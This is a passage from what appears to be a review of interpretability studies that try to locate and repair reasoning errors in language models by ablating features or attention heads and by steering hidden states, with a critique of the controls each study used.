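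The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may have to remove a large share of a layer. On the bracket task it deleted 100 of the 128 directions, and deleting 100 random ones eliminated between 31% and 64% of the accuracy above guessing. The networks were much smaller than the models in the error studies, and the probes predicted a running count or state rather than a mistake.

The same check would be easy to apply to the error direction that Yuan and colleagues subtracted. If a new probe could still predict errors afterwards, the small effect of the subtraction would be weak evidence of whether the model uses information about errors.

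### Switching off one multiplication feature

Zhao and colleagues report repairing a reasoning error that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made when evaluating (7 * ((5 + 9) + 7)). The model correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98 when it should have added 7 to 14. This error led to a final answer of 105 instead of 147.

Their graph-based classifier flagged the multiplication as an error. Feature 91814 in the last layer, which they associated with multiplication, was highly active in the graph. They ran the model again up to the mistake and set this feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21, multiplied 21 by 7 and reached 147.

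This is good evidence that the feature affected what the model wrote at that point. Zhao and colleagues go further and argue that the patterns their classifier detects are causally involved in errors. They describe two repairs, this one and another in which they strengthened a feature that was too weak, but give no success rate over a larger set of errors. They call the study exploratory and say the method is not a general solution.

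They also don't compare the repair with the effect of switching off other features. If the model was almost evenly split between multiplying and adding, many small changes might have changed its choice. Switching off random features that were equally active at the same point would test this. Switching off feature 91814 before correct multiplications would also show how often that causes new errors.

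A simpler explanation is possible because the feature is in the last layer, whose output goes directly into the probabilities for the next token. Switching off the feature may have done little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely. The decision to multiply too early could have come from earlier layers, with this feature only helping to put it into words. Forbidding the word "Multiply" at that point, without changing any feature, would show whether the repair required access to the model's internals.

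### Switching off attention heads

Li and colleagues tested a repair on many more examples and with better controls. As described earlier, they had found attention heads that supported wrong predictions in long chains of reasoning. They then developed a procedure that switches such heads off while the model is writing:

1. When the model is unusually uncertain about the next token, the procedure intervenes.
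2. A separate small language model reads the text so far and picks three heads from a list of eight to ten.
3. The main model predicts the token three times, each time with one of these heads switched off.
4. A majority vote among the three predictions decides the token.

Average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 41.7% to 48.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and by 1.6 to 6.4 points for the other three models. Each task had only about 100 test problems, so many individual gains are uncertain, but accuracy increased in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

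In another version, the procedure received the exact locations of the errors, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 61.3%. This is an upper limit that an operator could not reach. The setup also favours any intervention, since changing a token known to be wrong can hardly make it worse.

The controls make the results more convincing. On three tasks, the trained selector did better than a random choice from the same list of heads, even when both were given the locations of the errors, so the benefit depended on which head the procedure switched off. Li and colleagues also tried forbidding the model's original token and choosing another, the kind of control that the multiplication repair lacks. This helped slightly on one task but lowered accuracy considerably on two others, so forcing a different token was not enough to produce the benefit.

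These experiments provide better evidence than a single repair that particular components contribute to errors. They don't show that the signal a correctness probe detects also contributes, because the procedure never uses a probe for errors. It uses token probabilities to decide when to intervene and the text to decide where. The tasks are also artificial, and the selector learned from errors on five of the seven. On the other two, Qwen2.5-7B still gained 4.0 and 4.9 points, while Llama-3-8B lost a point on one and gained 3.3 on the other.

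### A different direction for each question

Mehrafarin and Konstas obtained the largest improvements. For each question, they averaged the successful states from their copying experiment to get c⁺ and the unsuccessful ones to get c⁻, and calculated

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

They then gave the model the direct prompt, which asks for an immediate answer. They turned the model's last hidden state to point along d without changing its length, and let the model continue normally.

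| Average accuracy over 25 tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct prompt, turned along d | 85% | 86% |
| Direct prompt, turned along c⁻ | 9% | 16% |
| Direct prompt, turned along the task's average d | 46% | 50% |

The turned state also recovered the right answer for 64% of the questions that Llama had failed both with and without written reasoning, and for 70% of those that Qwen had failed.

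An operator could not use this method on a new question, because sorting successful states from unsuccessful ones requires knowing the correct answer. The directions may therefore contain the answer. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", any state that makes the model more likely to say "yes" counts as successful. On mathematics problems, the model often wrote short calculations before its answer, so at least on those problems, the directions seem to do more than supply the final answer.

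The comparison with c⁻ shows that the direction matters, since c⁻ comes from the same reasoning, but it doesn't show that d is related to correctness in general. As a control, researchers could choose a wrong answer for each question, label a state successful if it leads to that answer, and build a direction in the same way. If turning the state along this direction produced the wrong answer as reliably as d produces the right one, the method would control which answer the model gives rather than how well it reasons.

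A linear probe for this task could recognise successful states on new questions, so those states have something in common across questions. Yet the average direction for a task did not improve accuracy, even on the questions it came from. This matters for error probes because a general signal that something is wrong may not contain the information needed to correct it. To correct "6 × 4 = 26", the model needs the number 24, but a direction that represents only "error" would be the same for every miscalculation.
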